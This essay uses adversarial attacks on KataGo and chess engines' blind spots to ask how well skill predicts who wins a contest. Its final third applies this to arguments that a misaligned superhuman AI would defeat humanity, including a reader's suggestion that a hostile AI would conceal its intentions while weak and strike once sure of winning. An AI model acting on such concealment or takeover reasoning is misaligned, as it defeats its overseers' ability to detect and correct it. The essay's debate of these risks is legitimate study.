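In an odds game, the stronger player starts with an obvious disadvantage. Tony Wang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a much stronger player can also lose from an ordinary starting position. They trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Their best attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet these programs lose to human amateurs.

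In Go, players surround and capture groups of stones. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attack and learned to carry it out without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against a program running KataGo.

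Ratings would have given the attacker almost no chance against KataGo. If an amateur beats the attacker nine times out of ten, and KataGo beats the amateur 999 times out of 1,000, the Elo formula multiplies the two odds and gives the attacker about one win in 9,000 games. These three players don't fit on the single scale that the formula assumes. A statistical forecaster who had watched the attacker play KataGo a few dozen times could easily have predicted the winner of the next game.

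A forecast based on goal and competence would also have wrongly predicted a win, because KataGo was trying to win and was extremely good at Go. KataGo's usual opponents rarely reach the positions it misjudges. Suppose a program blunders in one of every 10,000 positions it normally meets. Over 40 moves, an ordinary opponent will see such a blunder in only about 0.4% of games. An opponent who knows how to steer the game into those positions could see one in almost every game. To forecast a win, we need to know how well the program plays in the positions this opponent can bring about.

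A mechanistic model did help the attackers. During training, their program used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, and found the weakness by trial and error rather than through an analysis of KataGo's design. The attackers were like the novice who runs a copy of Stockfish, except that they used the copy to find a way to win.

The weakness was harder to explain than to exploit. One possible explanation was that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, had trouble following a ring of stones all the way round. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested a version with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They also tried training KataGo on examples of the attack, and training it repeatedly against new attackers. Some of these defences stopped known attacks,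 but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with another version of the ring attack.

In early 2023, an amateur Go player who had learned the attack had good reason to expect a win against KataGo, even though KataGo's goal, program and past results had not changed. The club player has no similar method for beating Stockfish. If someone published one, Stockfish's record would be a poor guide to its games against people who had read it.

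### Blocked positions in chess

Chess engines have trouble with fortresses, positions in which the side with less material can keep the other side's pieces out. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game in which Stockfish judged that it was almost certain to beat Leela. Leela then gave up its queen for a less valuable piece and set up a fortress. The game continued for another 85 moves and ended in a draw. Humans can readily see that Stockfish's queen and rooks had no square from which to break through.

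An engine can miss this because it searches only a limited number of moves ahead. If nothing changes in those moves, it still has more material at the end, and its evaluation may still count that as a winning advantage. Someone who understood this could predict that an engine would overestimate its winning chances in blocked positions, but would still have to recognise the fortress to predict a draw. A club player watching this game could have forecast the result better than Stockfish despite being worse at finding moves. The weakness is narrow, and Stockfish still won the match.

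Humans have tried to use closed positions against engines. VnExpress reports that Benjamin won his first two games against Leela in closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a type of position it calls a long-standing weakness of chess engines. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, a forum member rated 2082 on Lichess posted three draws against Leela at rook odds. He locked the pawns together, then spent most of the longer games moving his king back and forth between two squares.

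The draws are weaker evidence of a blind spot than Benjamin's wins. Leela Chess Zero explains that Leela at odds plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50%, so it often accepts an early draw when the opening goes badly. A draw without a rook is a good result against such an opponent but a poor one for a human who could have won with the extra rook, and ratings don't distinguish between the two.

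### Positions where skill makes no difference

In some positions, such as a king and rook against a lone king, extra skill can't change the result, so a forecaster who knows the winning method can ignore the players' ratings.

The same may be true of whole games at a high enough level. If the normal starting position is a draw, more skill makes no difference once both players are good enough never to lose.

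A position that is lost against perfect play can still be winnable against a real opponent. Leela starts from such a position whenever it plays without its queen. If an opponent has a 90% chance of carrying out the winning plan without a serious mistake, the stronger player can win at most 10% of the time, however good it is. If the opponent's chance falls to 20% because the plan is long and time is short, that limit rises to 80%. Whether a bad starting position settles the result therefore depends on how hard it is for this opponent to win from the other side.

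A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, but beat Leela within about ten games when it played without its bishops and knights. They thought Leela had too few pieces left to avoid exchanges until its opponent blundered.

### From chess to open-ended contests

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the chess forecast to superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods would give such an AI goals that its makers didn't choose, that these goals would bring it into conflict with humanity, and that humanity would lose. They think the winner is easier to predict than the moves, as with Stockfish, and they don't claim to know how the AI would win.

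They also think a more capable opponent has a bigger advantage when people don't fully understand the rules. One of their examples is the Aztecs, who had no way to foresee guns when the first Spanish ships arrived. On this view, the fact that we can't describe how an AI would defeat us is no reason to think it couldn't.

Chess supports only the last step of this argument. The club player already knows that Stockfish is built to win and that the game has begun. Stockfish's victories, however many, can't show whether an AI would have goals that conflict with ours.

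Critics also object that chess differs from most conflicts because both sides start with equal forces, can see the whole board and must follow fixed rules. titotal focuses on the equal forces. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replies that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and that people might have an even larger advantage over an AI that depended on them for electricity and computers.

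Leela's results weaken this reply without refuting it. They show that titotal's games underestimated what a skilled player can do without a queen, because Stockfish didn't play to exploit human mistakes. But titotal is still right that some disadvantages are too large for skill to overcome, and the commenter who had hardly played chess found one. Nobody knows how to convert computers, armies or money into missing chess pieces, so we can't use odds games to predict whether skill would overcome the disadvantage in a real conflict.

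In chess, the players also agree on the handicap before they start. One reader replied to titotal that a hostile AI would stay hidden while it was weak and wait until it was sure of winning. Another pointed out that human players regularly beat computer opponents in strategy games, even when the computer gets extra resources. Both replies give reasons to expect the more intelligent side to win, but the first depends on the AI being able to hide its intentions from people who are looking for them.

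Incomplete information could help either side. A chess engine can calculate the consequences of a move from the board in front of it, but it cannot work out a fact that it has no evidence about. On the other hand, titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would tend to favour the more intelligent side. Luck reduces the advantage of skill. In the model of small advantages with no head start, quadrupling the random spread on each turn cuts the better player's chance of being ahead after 40 turns from 94% to 65%.

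Fixed rules make forecasts safer because they limit what a surprising move can do. A novice can't predict Stockfish's next move, but can list every legal one. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a crosspost of titotal's essay, notes that a losing chess player could turn over the board, but would probably forfeit the game. In a conflict without a referee, a move like that might work. Either side could make such a move, so removing the rules helps whichever side finds and uses one first. It also makes it harder to judge how large the stronger side's advantage is.

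The club player can also draw on thousands of Stockfish's past games, but nobody has a record of conflicts between humanity and a more intelligent AI. So Shah's objection to relying on past success in new situations is stronger for predictions about such a conflict than for predictions about chess.

"More intelligent" may be too simple a description. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. They argue that because there are so many possible goals and environments, any way of combining them into one score would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be a "strange" intelligence, superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. They also expect it to make surprising mistakes even in areas where it excels, as KataGo does in Go.

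If they are right, a forecaster predicting the winner of an open-ended contest has to consider which abilities it will require and whether either side can steer it towards the other's weaknesses, as well as ranking the two sides. A single chess rating works as well as it does because every game uses much the same abilities and most opponents don't know how to find an engine's blind spots.

A strange mistake doesn't show that an AI is weak in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that people lack intelligence. They also warn against inferring broad ability from an outstanding result on one kind of test.

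People might not find a dangerous AI's weaknesses in time to use them. The researchers who beat KataGo could play a fixed copy of it as often as they liked, with no penalty for losing. An AI's developers can test copies similarly before they release it, but people already in a conflict with one might get only one attempt. An AI could also study our mistakes. Leela learned to beat grandmasters while starting without one of its rooks, after its developers tuned it on games against an imitation of human play.
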